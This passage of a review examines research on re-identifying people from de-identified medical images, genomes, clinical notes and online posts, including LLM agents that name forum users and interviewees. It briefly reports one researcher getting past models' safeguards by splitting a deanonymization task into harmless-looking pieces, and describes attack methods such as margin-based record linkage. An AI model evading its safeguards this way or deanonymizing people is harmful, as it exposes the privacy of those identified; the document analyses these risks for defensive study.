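| UK Biobank | 4,339 | 1 | 97.2% |
| AREDS | 8,510 | 4.7 | 97.6% |

Guessing would succeed about once in several thousand attempts. Image quality made the biggest difference. The system was right 99.9% of the time on the better half of UK Biobank photographs and 93.5% of the time on the worse half. It did best when the photograph was centred on the optic disc, where the large vessels enter the eye.

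These rates average over short and long gaps between photographs. The system can match someone photographed in 1995, 2003 and 2010 by using the 2003 image, so a high success rate over a thirty-year study does not mean that it usually had to match photographs taken thirty years apart. The galleries are also small compared with a national screening programme. The researchers saw no sign that gallery size affected the results, but all three galleries held between about 4,000 and 9,000 eyes, too narrow a range to show what would happen with millions.

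In 2025 Nebbia and colleagues reported that a foundation model, a large model trained for general use and then adapted, ranked the right patient first in 82.3% of searches. The gallery held only about 180 patients, with nearly 22 images each. Engelmann and colleagues replied that near-identical images explained the result. Photographs from the same visit and the same camera can look almost the same, so matching them is weak evidence that the eye itself is recognisable. Vargas Quiros and colleagues therefore kept only one photograph of each region per visit and camera. Their results fell by 0.7 percentage points in AREDS and 0.3 in UK Biobank, with no measurable change in Rotterdam. Engelmann and colleagues may well be right about the 2025 experiment, but near-identical images do not explain the newer results.

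Before the final test, the team used the system to look for mislabeled photographs in the collections. It flagged photographs that did not resemble the others in the same record, and an expert who could not see the system's score visually compared the blood vessels. In the Rotterdam test images, the expert confirmed that 363 photographs, about 0.6% of the total, were filed under the wrong eye or person. In UK Biobank, the expert confirmed 23 errors, all of which mixed up the left and right eyes.

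When the researchers set the system to raise five false alarms per 1,000 correctly filed photographs, it missed 0.4 of every 1,000 misfiled ones in Rotterdam, 9.3 in UK Biobank and 1.1 in AREDS. If a hospital had 100,000 photographs and 0.6% were misfiled, a system with the Rotterdam error rates would flag nearly all 600 misfiled photographs and about 500 correctly filed ones. Staff would check about 1,100 photographs instead of 100,000.

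The team reasonably removed confirmed errors from the test. It also removed photographs in which no anatomy was visible, about 6% of the UK Biobank images. An intruder could not identify anyone from those, so the success rates apply only to usable photographs.

Retinal photographs remain identifiable after cropping. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, which used 30,836 photographs of 4,500 people, reports 96.8% accuracy at deciding whether two full photographs show the same person, and 91.9% when everything but the optic disc is cropped out. People can also be re-identified from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) added a small classifier to existing foundation models and found that the models' output enables re-identification,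 even without retraining the models for that purpose.

### Linking images to written reports

*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether public AI models can match an X-ray to the radiologist's report on it. The report describes the X-ray in words, so the match cannot rely on the shape of the ribs. Vision-language models extend metric learning to two kinds of data by placing images and texts in the same space, with each X-ray close to its own report. Developers release such models for medical research, and a standard test of their quality is how often they find the right report for an image.

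The researchers imagine a hospital that publishes its X-rays but restricts access to the reports. Someone who already has reports on the same patients, perhaps as an authorised researcher, downloads the X-rays and tries to match each report to its image. If the reports include patients' names, each correct match puts a name to an X-ray and to anything published with it.

The standard test can understate the risk that an intruder will match a chest X-ray to its report. Across eight models and three collections of chest X-rays, the best model ranked the right report first for only 0.40% of images. This figure is an average over every image, but an opportunistic intruder can choose to attempt only the easiest ones. The intruder can also discard any report whose patient has the wrong sex or age.

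The researchers therefore measure what they call selective linkage precision. For each image, the intruder first keeps only the reports that match its published details, and the model scores those that remain. The intruder then calculates the margin, which is the difference between the best score and the second best. A large margin means that one report stands out. The intruder keeps the k images with the largest margins and ignores the rest. Selective linkage precision is the share of those k links that are correct:

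P(k) = (number of correct links among the k chosen) / k

The intruder can do all of this without knowing the correct answers. The hospital knows them, so it can calculate the precision before it publishes anything. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Google's MedSigLIP-448, on the ReXGradient-160K collection with k set to 100. Projection is the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest.

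| Details used to narrow the search | Median number of candidate reports | Correct among the 100 chosen | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,587 | 2.0% | 0.004% |
| Sex, five-year age band, projection | 327 | 67.7% | 3.6% |
| The same plus year of the X-ray | 24 | 99.1% | 19.9% |

With three ordinary details, about two in three of the chosen links are correct. Recall is only about 0.3% (some 68 correct links out of 25,728 eligible images), but the intruder has good reason to trust the links.

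The published details can identify some reports on their own, so the researchers also tested the attack without the model. An intruder who picked the images with the fewest candidate reports and guessed would be right 25% of the time. On the images that the combined attack selected, which generally had more candidates, matching on the details alone found none of the right reports. The model therefore improves matching a lot. When the year is also known, the model doesn't account for all of the 99%, because one guess in five would be correct without it.

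The 67.7% precision also depends on good conditions. It fell to 37.2% when the researchers searched all 123,100 studies in the collection instead of the test portion, to 41.3% when each published detail had a 5% error rate, and to 56.0% when the right report was removed for a quarter of the images. In that last case, the margin separated images whose report was present from those whose report was absent no better than chance. An intruder with an incomplete set of reports would therefore be confident about some wrong links and unable to tell which ones were wrong.

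With k at 1,000, precision was 28.7% on ReXGradient-160K but only 14.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 6.4% on CheXpert Plus. MedSigLIP's training data included MIMIC-CXR, so the model may have matched some of those records because it had memorized them.

One defence, having a language model rewrite the reports, left the precision roughly unchanged. Reducing each report to a checklist of 14 findings cut it from 28.7% to 2.0%, but the checklists left out which side a problem was on and how severe it was. The team also retrained part of another model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training record can influence the result, and precision on MIMIC-CXR rose from 22% to 47%. Differential privacy protects the records a model learns from, but this attack uses the model's general skill on records it may never have seen. Leaving out the year of the X-ray looks like a more practical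 precaution for a hospital.

### Matches without names

In all of these experiments, the intruder needs a second medical record that already has a name. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, propose the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern unique to one person without learning who the person is. They also collect published results for other kinds of data. Software has told people apart with accuracies of 91–100% from electrocardiograms, about 87% from continuous glucose readings, and 56–97% from fitness tracker signals. Their table gives no gallery sizes, so the figures are hard to compare with one another or with a realistic search.

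For retinal images, Vargas Quiros and colleagues consider malicious use highly unlikely because databases that link retinal photographs to names are mostly inside clinics, and privacy law restricts who can see them. The researchers accept that such databases can leak, and they share their model only with verified users who sign an agreement, partly because a freely available model might lead regulators to restrict the sharing of eye images. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, Rui Santos and colleagues accept in a 2026 commentary that foundation models in general may retain biometric information, but argue that several factors limit re-identification in practice.

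As with brain scans, the weak point is that hospital and insurance staff can look at named images as part of their job. Matching two nameless records can also do some harm. If the same chest X-ray patient appears in two public datasets, one listing age and diagnosis and the other region and dates, linking them gives an intruder more quasi-identifiers for that person.

If a model could turn a scan into a picture of the patient's face, the scan could be matched to named photographs, which are common, and named medical images would be unnecessary. *MirrorNet* (Simkó, 2026) reports a step towards this, using two linked networks to translate between scans and ordinary identifying images of patients. From an unseen scan, the system produced what Simkó calls a recognisable likeness, and he concludes that a scan is in effect a photograph of the patient. The evidence in the abstract is an average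 error of 0.163 in the region of the image that shows identity. Like the distances for faces rebuilt from head scans, this figure is not a match rate, and a picture can have a low error just because it resembles an average person of the patient's age and sex. Geneticists argued at length about the same problem after a company tried to predict faces from DNA.

### Predicting faces from DNA

In 2017 Craig Venter and colleagues at his company, Human Longevity, published *Identification of individuals by trait prediction using whole-genome sequencing data*. They sequenced the genomes of 1,061 people and measured their faces, voices, height and weight. They trained models to predict each trait from the genome, and combined the predictions to match each genome to a person. They acknowledged that most of the traits, used individually, added little accuracy beyond ancestry and demographic information.

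In the main test, the software received one genome and the measurements of ten people, one of whom had provided the genome. It picked the right person 74% of the time using every trait, and 58% of the time using only the shape and colour of the face. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Reviewers of the paper and one of its co-authors said that it overstated how well genes can identify a person, according to Scientific American's *Geneticists Pan Paper That Claims to Predict a Person's Face from DNA*. Mark Shriver, an anthropologist who works on the same problem, said the team had too few participants to find the genes that distinguish people, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Craig Venter says genome sequencing can predict faces*. Other critics said that the predicted faces were close to averages for the person's race and sex. Most people look roughly like that average and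 would therefore look roughly like their predicted face.

The geneticist Yaniv Erlich quantified this objection by sorting the participants into 120 groups, using six ethnicities, two sexes and ten age bands, and then guessing at random within the right group. This crude method did as well as Venter's algorithm. If that result holds, an intruder would gain almost nothing from predicting facial features beyond ethnicity, sex and age.

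Lippert, Sabatini and colleagues (2017) reply in *No major flaws in “Identification of individuals by trait prediction”* that Erlich gave his method the correct age, sex and ethnicity, whereas their algorithm had to predict these from DNA. Its age predictions were off by eight years on average. They therefore regard Erlich's result as the most that a perfect predictor of those three traits could achieve. They also say they never claimed to identify people by face alone.

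Their own figures mostly support Erlich, although they are right that the two methods started with different information. When all ten candidates had the same sex and ethnicity, the full algorithm's success rate fell from 74% to between 24% and 31%. Age alone gave a success rate of 16% to 22%, and all the other traits together, including the face, added 6 to 13 percentage points. Among European men, the predicted face was right 13% of the time, barely better than guessing. A shared genome often comes with the participant's age, sex and ethnicity, so an intruder would learn little new by predicting them.

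### Matching genomes to public photographs

Venter's team had detailed three-dimensional images of its volunteers' faces, but an intruder would more likely have a snapshot from a website. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik, 2021) tested that situation with 126 people who had posted their genomes on OpenSNP, a public site for sharing genetic data. The researchers found public photographs of all 126, some on OpenSNP and others on websites where the person used the same username. It was far easier to find these volunteers' faces through their usernames than through their DNA.

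The researchers trained neural networks to estimate four visible traits from a photograph: sex, hair colour, eye colour and skin colour. They then ranked genomes by how likely each was to produce that combination of traits. The right genome came first in at most about 25% of cases when there were ten candidates, and almost never when there were more than a hundred. Reaching 25% would require the software to read every trait correctly, but it often got eye colour wrong, and people also dye their hair or wear coloured lenses.

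Better software would not help much, because four traits do not contain enough information. The method distinguishes two sexes and three categories for each of the other three traits, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible descriptions. Two photographs with the same description produce the same ranking of genomes, so at most 54 people can have their own genome ranked first. In a database of 1,000 people, that limits the success rate to 5.4%. The real limit is lower because many descriptions are rare and others fit a large share of the population.

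A larger set of traits would raise this limit, and the researchers warn that high-resolution 3D photography could increase the risk, though they expect it to remain limited. They also expect real success rates to be lower than in their test, which was closed-set. For people who are still worried, they show that adding calculated noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, can reduce matching accuracy to chance or below.

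### Identification through relatives

Comparing DNA with DNA works much better than comparing it with faces. Millions of people have taken consumer genetic tests, and many upload the results to genealogy websites to find relatives. Relatives share stretches of DNA, and the amount shared indicates how closely two people are related. If an unnamed genome partly matches a named user's, a genealogist can build the user's family tree and look for someone of the right age and sex in the right place. US police used this method in 2018 to find a suspect in the Golden State Killer case.

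In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used the genomes of 1.28 million customers to project that about 60% of such searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents. The team expected that the technique could soon be used to trace nearly any American of European descent.

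To test the technique on research data, the team took an anonymous woman's genome from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of genetic variation in about 2,500 people. They uploaded it to the genealogy website GEDmatch and identified her within hours, according to The Scientist's *Technique to Track Golden State Killer Suspect Could Find You Too*. In Science News's *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, a geneticist not involved in the work said official assurances about such data were "clearly untrue".

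One success does not establish a success rate, and the 60% refers to finding a relative, which is only the first step in identifying someone. CeCe Moore, a genealogist who uses the method in criminal cases, said that matching DNA to one person is harder than the paper suggests, because every case has its own obstacles. One technical obstacle is that forensic samples often yield less genetic data than a consumer test. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* (Di Scala, Grisedale and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of inferring family relationships from a kit that reads a reduced set of markers. An openly published research genome usually doesn't have that problem.

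To identify the patient in an unnamed X-ray or retinal image, an intruder needs a named image of the same patient. Genealogy databases weaken this protection for genomes, because a named cousin's test result may be enough to identify a research participant, who has no say in whether the cousin uploads it.

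## Inferring identity from de-identified clinical notes

A clinical note can point to a patient because doctors and nurses write about symptoms and treatment, and often about family, work and hobbies too. Researchers want the notes because the coded parts of a health record leave out much of this detail. At the University of California, San Francisco, for example, the score a radiologist gives a mammogram appears only in the written report, according to the 2020 paper *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*. Philter is a free program that removes identifying details from notes by searching for patterns such as dates and checking words against lists of known identifiers and safe terms.

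Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that even a perfect program of this kind would leave patients open to re-identification.

### Indirect paths to identity

The argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A patient's identity, which here includes things like address and occupation, has arrows to three kinds of detail: sensitive ones such as birth date and ZIP code, medical ones such as a diagnosis, and incidental ones such as a hobby. All three have arrows to the note. De-identification cuts the arrow from the sensitive details to the note, but two indirect paths remain:

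note ← diagnosis ← identity → ZIP code

note ← hobby ← identity → ZIP code

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a cleaned note that still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman and, because dressage is expensive, that she probably lives in a wealthy area, which narrows down the ZIP code that the hospital removed. The hospital could prevent the inference about wealth by deleting hobbies, but preventing the inference about age and sex would mean deleting the diagnosis, and then the note would be of little use for medical research.

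The graph shows where information can leak but not how much. The arrow would look the same whether a diagnosis was ten times as common in one neighbourhood as in another or only 1% more common. To measure the leak, the team collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York City, and de-identified them with Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, to predict facts about each patient from the de-identified text, using 80% of the patients for training and 10% for the final test. They started with a version trained only on general text, so that it had no clinical information beforehand.

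One of the facts was the patient's borough. The researchers measured success by AUC, as in the chest X-ray experiment, but reported it as a percentage.

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| De-identified note | 78.35% |
| Identified note | 82.78% |

De-identifying the notes reduced the model's performance by only 4.43 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

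That conclusion seems too strong. A home address would reveal the borough almost every time, so an AUC of 82.78% on identified notes suggests that the model rarely had an address to read. If the notes contained few addresses, removing them would make little difference. Predicting a patient's borough also falls far short of identifying the patient by name. The diagnosis-only result is the cleanest test of the graph, since it excludes everything else in the note, and it shows a real but weak signal.

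The jump from 58.57% to 78.35% may have come from incidental details in the notes, as the graph predicts, or from identifiers that Philter missed. NYU Langone has three sites with different patient populations, so the name of a clinic or building left in a note could be a good clue to the patient's borough.

### Identifiers that tools and annotators miss

Philter leaves some identifiers behind. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several de-identification tools on notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the real identifiers. Philter found 91.5% of the 889 identifiers in a set of intensive-care nursing notes and missed 76. In a larger set of hospital discharge summaries, it caught at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers but covered only 83.3% of their characters, so fragments stayed readable. It also removed 7.8% of the ordinary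 text in the nursing notes, far more than the other tools did. The best combination of tools, which included a language model running on a local computer, found 98.9% of the identifiers in the nursing notes.

All these scores depend on a reference annotation, a copy of the notes in which people have marked the identifiers. A tool gets no penalty for missing an identifier that the annotators also missed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens with names that only make sense locally.

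Researchers tested how well eight large language models and two purpose-built tools could find identifiers in 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them, compared with 75.9% for Stanford's TiDE, which ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in one run, of which 61 were local, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital and building names such as Mark Wallace Tower. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61.

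The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which the usual scoring counts as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. The team then corrected the annotation of the ten notes with the most disagreements, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, the share of identifiers found by the model with basic instructions fell from 97.2% under the old annotation to 84.7% under the new one, so the share it missed was about five times as large as first measured.

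The ten notes were the worst cases, so the correction would be smaller for a typical note. The expert's 49 items also came from those notes and involved only 22 different terms, so they don't show that all 414 were genuine. But the annotators missed the hospital's own abbreviation even though they had been specifically trained to spot local identifiers.

A hospital's name is a quasi-identifier, which means it can help identify a patient when combined with other information. Palacios and colleagues illustrate this with Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of hospital discharge data from Washington State, which listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names or addresses. Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each.

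The NYU study's 78.35% therefore can't all count as evidence for the causal graph. Some of it may instead reflect flaws in Philter that a better tool could fix. Repeating the experiment on notes cleaned by a tool configured with the names of NYU's clinics would help separate the two explanations.

### From six predictions to one patient

The NYU team then tested whether such predictions could identify individual patients. The model predicted six attributes for each note in the test set: sex (two options), borough (six, including "others"), the year of the note (ten), its month (twelve), whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median (two), and public or private insurance (two). The researchers chose these to approximate the ZIP code, birth date and sex that Sweeney had used in the Weld case.

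The simulated intruder looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random. The attack succeeds only if the right patient is in the group and the intruder then picks that patient:

P(re-identification) = P(patient is in the group) × 1/(size of the group)

The intruder can make the group larger by accepting, say, the two most likely boroughs instead of one. A larger group is more likely to include the patient, but if it does, a random pick from it is less likely to be the patient, as these invented numbers show.

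| Predictions accepted | Chance that the patient is in the group | Size of group | Chance of re-identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest value of each attribute | 5% | 20 | 0.25% |
| A few likely values | 30% | 90 | 0.33% |
| Nearly every value | 90% | 9,000 | 0.01% |

The researchers tried every combination of settings and reported the best. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on the other five attributes, even with as few as 1,000 training notes. At the best setting, the chance of re-identification was 0.34%, about 37 times higher than the baseline, which guesses the most common value of each attribute without using the note and reached at most 0.0091%.

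The baseline is close to a blind guess. If the most common values fit a fifth of the patients, that group includes the right patient one time in five, but the intruder then has to pick one person from a fifth of the database. The chance of picking the right patient is therefore one divided by the number of people in the database. That is 0.006% for the roughly 17,000 test patients and 0.0006% for all 170,283 patients. The reported baseline is much nearer the first figure, so the database in the attack seems to have held only the test patients. If so, the model led to the right person for about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients, compared with about one for a blind guess.

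### What the 0.34% depends on

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to larger populations. They correctly calculate that it implies re-identifying roughly 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records on 50,920 adult patients from a Boston hospital. They also write that accepting the rate as safe would expose "over 800,000" of the 278 million people in US urban areas, but 0.34% of 278 million is about 945,000.

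The assumption that the rate stays the same in a larger database is a bigger problem than the arithmetic slip. If the mix of people doesn't change, every group grows in proportion to the database, so the expected number of correct picks stays at about 58 whether the database holds 17,000 people or 278 million.

Even with perfect predictions, an intruder could make only about 5,760 correct picks in the whole country, far short of 800,000, because the six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. The 54 descriptions in the experiment that matched genomes to photographs limited correct picks in the same way. To reach 945,000, the intruder would need the urban population to be split into more than 16,000 separate patient databases of the size used in the test, and would have to hold all of them and know which database each note came from.

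Jiang and colleagues also assume that the simulated intruder has a database that covers every patient and records when each note was written and how the patient was insured. They acknowledge that a partial database would make the attack harder. They mention voter lists as a possible source of outside data, but those lack hospital dates and insurance. Without the year and month of the note, the remaining attributes form only 48 combinations, so even perfect predictions would find at most 48 of the 17,000 test patients, fewer than the model found with the dates. An intruder with a voter list could use birth dates instead, since notes often mention a patient's age, but age was not among the experiment's six attributes.

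The model also had the advantage of training on about 178,000 notes from the same hospital, each labelled with the true attributes. An outsider would need stolen records or an employee's help to get such notes, and anyone with that access may already have the names. The result with 1,000 notes suggests that a small leak would be enough to start with, though predictions improved with more data.

The experiment treats everyone in the group as equally likely to be the patient, which understates the risk because a real intruder would read the note. Someone with a list of 90 candidates and a note about a pregnant dressage rider would not choose at random. Jiang and colleagues therefore call 0.34% a conservative lower bound and suggest that an AI agent searching the web could do much better. The limit of 5,760 also applies only to these six attributes, and a long note contains many more facts.

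The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many patients a real intruder would identify. It is too high for an intruder without the hospital's data, and perhaps much too low for one who has the data and puts some effort into each patient. It is still solid evidence that de-identified notes retain information about who the patient is.

Jiang and colleagues also describe HIPAA's Safe Harbor as treating data as either identified or safe. Their experiment is a fair criticism of that reading, but both of HIPAA's routes to de-identification leave some risk. Safe Harbor also lets hospitals leave in a patient's sex and the year of a note, which are two of the six details predicted in the experiment.

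### Re-identification as an audit

A hospital has to decide whether its notes are de-identified well enough to share. The usual method is to count missed identifiers, but the count is only as accurate as the annotation. Scaiano (2016) also argued that the usual scores do not accurately reflect a patient's risk of re-identification. For example, a leftover first name such as James and a leftover home address each count as one miss, even though the address is more identifying.

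Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, propose auditing de-identified notes by attacking them and counting how many patients the attack identifies. The audit needs only the patient profiles the hospital already holds, with details such as birth date, address and medical record number, so nobody has to annotate the notes by hand. The method works much like metric learning for X-rays, with one small language model for the notes and another for the profiles. The trained program ranks the profiles for each of the notes left out of its training, and a note fails the audit if the right patient ranks first.

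The team tried this on notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, using three de-identification tools, including Philter, and varying how much of the text each tool masked. With no masking, the program ranked the right patient first for about 90% of the notes. ClinicalBERT, the most effective tool, reduced this to about 40% by masking 5% of the text. With more than 20% of the text masked, the program still identified 9% of the patients in a database of several thousand.

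Morris and colleagues made their test much easier for the attacker than NYU's, which helps explain why their 9% is so much higher than NYU's 0.34%. They selected the notes that contained the most details from the patient's profile. An early version of the test used only the opening lines of each patient's first note, and the program was right 5% of the time. The pool was also smaller than NYU's, and the profiles were far more detailed than NYU's six attributes. The 9% is best read as the result for notes that were unusually hard to de-identify.

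About half of the successes on heavily masked notes came from quasi-identifiers. The program found one patient from age, sex and city alone, because nobody else in the database had that combination. Many people in a city's general population would share it.

A hospital can use the method to decide how much text to mask. It sets a limit, such as the program identifying fewer than 1% of patients, then runs the audit at several levels of masking to find the lowest one that meets the limit. Each run takes about ten hours on one graphics processor. On the Weill Cornell notes, masking 20% of the text would not have been enough.

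### Why the auditor has to be as good as the attacker

An audit may re-identify few patients because the notes are well de-identified or because the attack was weak. DIRI sometimes missed easy cases. About half of the lightly masked notes it matched to the wrong patient still contained an address, a birth date or a medical record number. A person with the database could have looked up the record number in seconds. In the examples that Morris and colleagues give, DIRI's wrong matches had confidence scores of at least 95%.

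Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how much the result of an audit depends on the auditor. They had a language model guess each identifying detail that people had masked by hand in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One version of the model answered directly and the other reasoned first. Each could consult either general material about the cases or, as a worst case, a collection that included the original judgments.

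| Material available | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| General | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Including the original judgments | 48.7% | 57.2% |

These are the shares of masked details that the model recovered exactly, at its best setting. They range from about one in seven to more than half, even though the documents and the masking were the same each time. Reasoning helped mainly when the model had useful information to reason about. The experiment used court judgments and measured how many details were recovered, rather than how many people were identified, so the percentages don't carry over to clinical notes. But a hospital that ran only the weakest of these audits would badly underestimate what a well-informed intruder could do.

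An audit is convincing only if the auditor is at least as capable as the intruder the hospital is worried about and has similar outside information. The hospital can partly check this by first running the auditor on the original notes. If the auditor fails to identify patients even there, a low score on the de-identified notes is not evidence that the de-identification worked. A model that declines to try would also score zero, which could be mistaken for perfect de-identification.

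An auditing program that reliably finds patients whose notes still identify them would also work for an intruder who had the notes and a similar set of profiles. The hospital has an advantage because it knows whose notes they are, so it can train the attack and count its successes, while an intruder often can't tell whether a name is right.

How capable an attacker to plan for depends partly on who can access the notes. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, argue that the risk is very low when researchers must use the notes inside a secure data environment. Such an environment, common in the UK, is a controlled computer system where approved researchers can work on the data but cannot remove it or bring in other datasets to match against it. They cite a review that found only six published attacks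 on health data, none on clinical text. Only one of the six attacks was on data that met an existing de-identification standard, and that attack re-identified about one person in 7,700.

Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the cleaning tool misses an identifier, that an intruder recognises it as real among the fake names the hospital substituted, and that the intruder can get access. For the first, they rely on reported recall of 97–99%, which seems too optimistic for some hospitals given the Houston results. The calculation also leaves out patients whom an intruder could identify from their diagnosis or circumstances even if the tool missed nothing. They discuss this risk separately, with the example of a tenant on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift, and say that nobody can quantify it for free text as they can for tables.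 The NYU study and DIRI are attempts to quantify it.

The access controls are the strongest part of their case, because they work against both kinds of attack. An intruder who can't bring a patient database into the system can't run the NYU attack there, however good the model is. But access controls don't protect notes that researchers download to their own computers. Morris and colleagues compare de-identification to encryption, which is secure only while computers can't break it. A hospital that keeps its notes in a secure environment can repeat the audit whenever a stronger model appears and restrict access if the notes fail, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

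## AI agents that name people from scattered clues

The simulated intruder in the NYU experiment on clinical notes started with a database of every possible patient. An intruder without one has to read the record for clues, search public sources for people who fit them, and check whether the best candidate is the right one. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, measured how long this takes people. Investigators tried to identify the 500 US participants in an eye-drop trial from its anonymised report, using sources such as social media, death records and voter lists. They found six suspected matches, had low confidence in all of them, and spent an average of 24.2 hours on each. The drug company didn't know the participants' names either, so it could not confirm any of the six.

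An AI agent can do the reading, searching and checking without supervision. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. If an attempt costs a few dollars, an intruder can try thousands of people without needing a reason to pick any one of them.

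### An agent with web search

Lermen's team, based mainly at ETH Zurich, tested whether agents could identify users of Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A language model first condensed each user's posts into a profile with details such as location, career and interests. An agent then received the profile, searched the web, compared sources, and either named the person or abstained. The team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists.

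| People to identify | Targets | Right names | Wrong names | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. For Hacker News, each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6, including failed attempts. Recall was lowest for the career discussions, probably because many of those posts discussed software jobs only in general terms.

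The test on scientists is the most realistic because the publisher of their interviews had tried to protect their identities. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published the Anthropic Interviewer dataset, which contains 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) showed that widely available models with web search could link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes agents linking weak clues to identities even during ordinary analysis.

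Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 of 125 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11. The researchers had no answer key, so they judged the names themselves. They considered nine to be right and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. They report this as at least 9 of 125 participants, or 7%, which counts the 92 scientists they did not try as failures.

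The rate is lower across the whole dataset. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that remained after several rounds of checking. Scientists are probably easier to find than most professionals because they publish their work under their own names.

### Testing without exposing strangers

Scoring an agent on truly anonymous accounts requires knowing who owns them, and finding out would expose the owners. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with people whose identities were known. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the Reddit academics had usernames that contained their real names. A language model removed their names, usernames, personal websites and similar identifiers, but left in employers, towns, interests and even the names of colleagues. The agent then had to recover the hidden identities.

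In other tests, researchers split one person's posts into two profiles and checked whether software could match the profiles. This gives the test a known correct answer without anyone learning who the person is.

Both methods make the task easier than it would be in practice. People who link their account to their CV probably reveal more about themselves than people who are trying to hide. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high.

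They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to average users, since an agent that abstains when unsure has no reason to guess wrong more often about them. That seems plausible, but they also conclude that any name the agent gives is likely to be correct in any setting, which doesn't follow. On Hacker News, the agent gave a wrong name for about 7% of targets. If it also misnamed 7% of more careful users but correctly named only 5% of them instead of 67%, its precision would fall from 90% to about 40%.

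### Matching profiles in a large collection

An agent that uses a commercial search engine makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed collection of profiles in four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from each person's posts.
2. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, much as metric learning does with X-rays, and finds the candidates closest to the target.
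3. A language model picks the best candidate from this shortlist or rejects them all. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. The system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

The main test was a search for known people. The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the share of people the system found when the researchers set the threshold so that 90% or 99% of accepted matches were right.

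| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full system | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step helps most when precision must be high. The search usually puts the right person on the shortlist, but its similarity scores don't reliably indicate whether the top candidate is correct.

The earlier method adapts an attack that Narayanan and Shmatikov published in 2008, which matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares people on a fixed list of attributes and gives rare ones more weight. The 0.1% is one person out of 987 and makes the method look a little worse than it was. The method ranked the right account first 5.1% of the time, but its scores did not show which matches to trust. It also wasn't designed to compare careers.

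For a fairer comparison, the researchers tested both methods on 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the main film forum and in at least one smaller one. They gave both methods only the users' opinions on films. At 99% precision, the new system found 2.8% of the users and the old method found none. The new system did so poorly because it had very little information. Nearly half of the users had only one film in common between the two places. The system found 1.2% of these users, compared with 17% of those with ten or more films in common.

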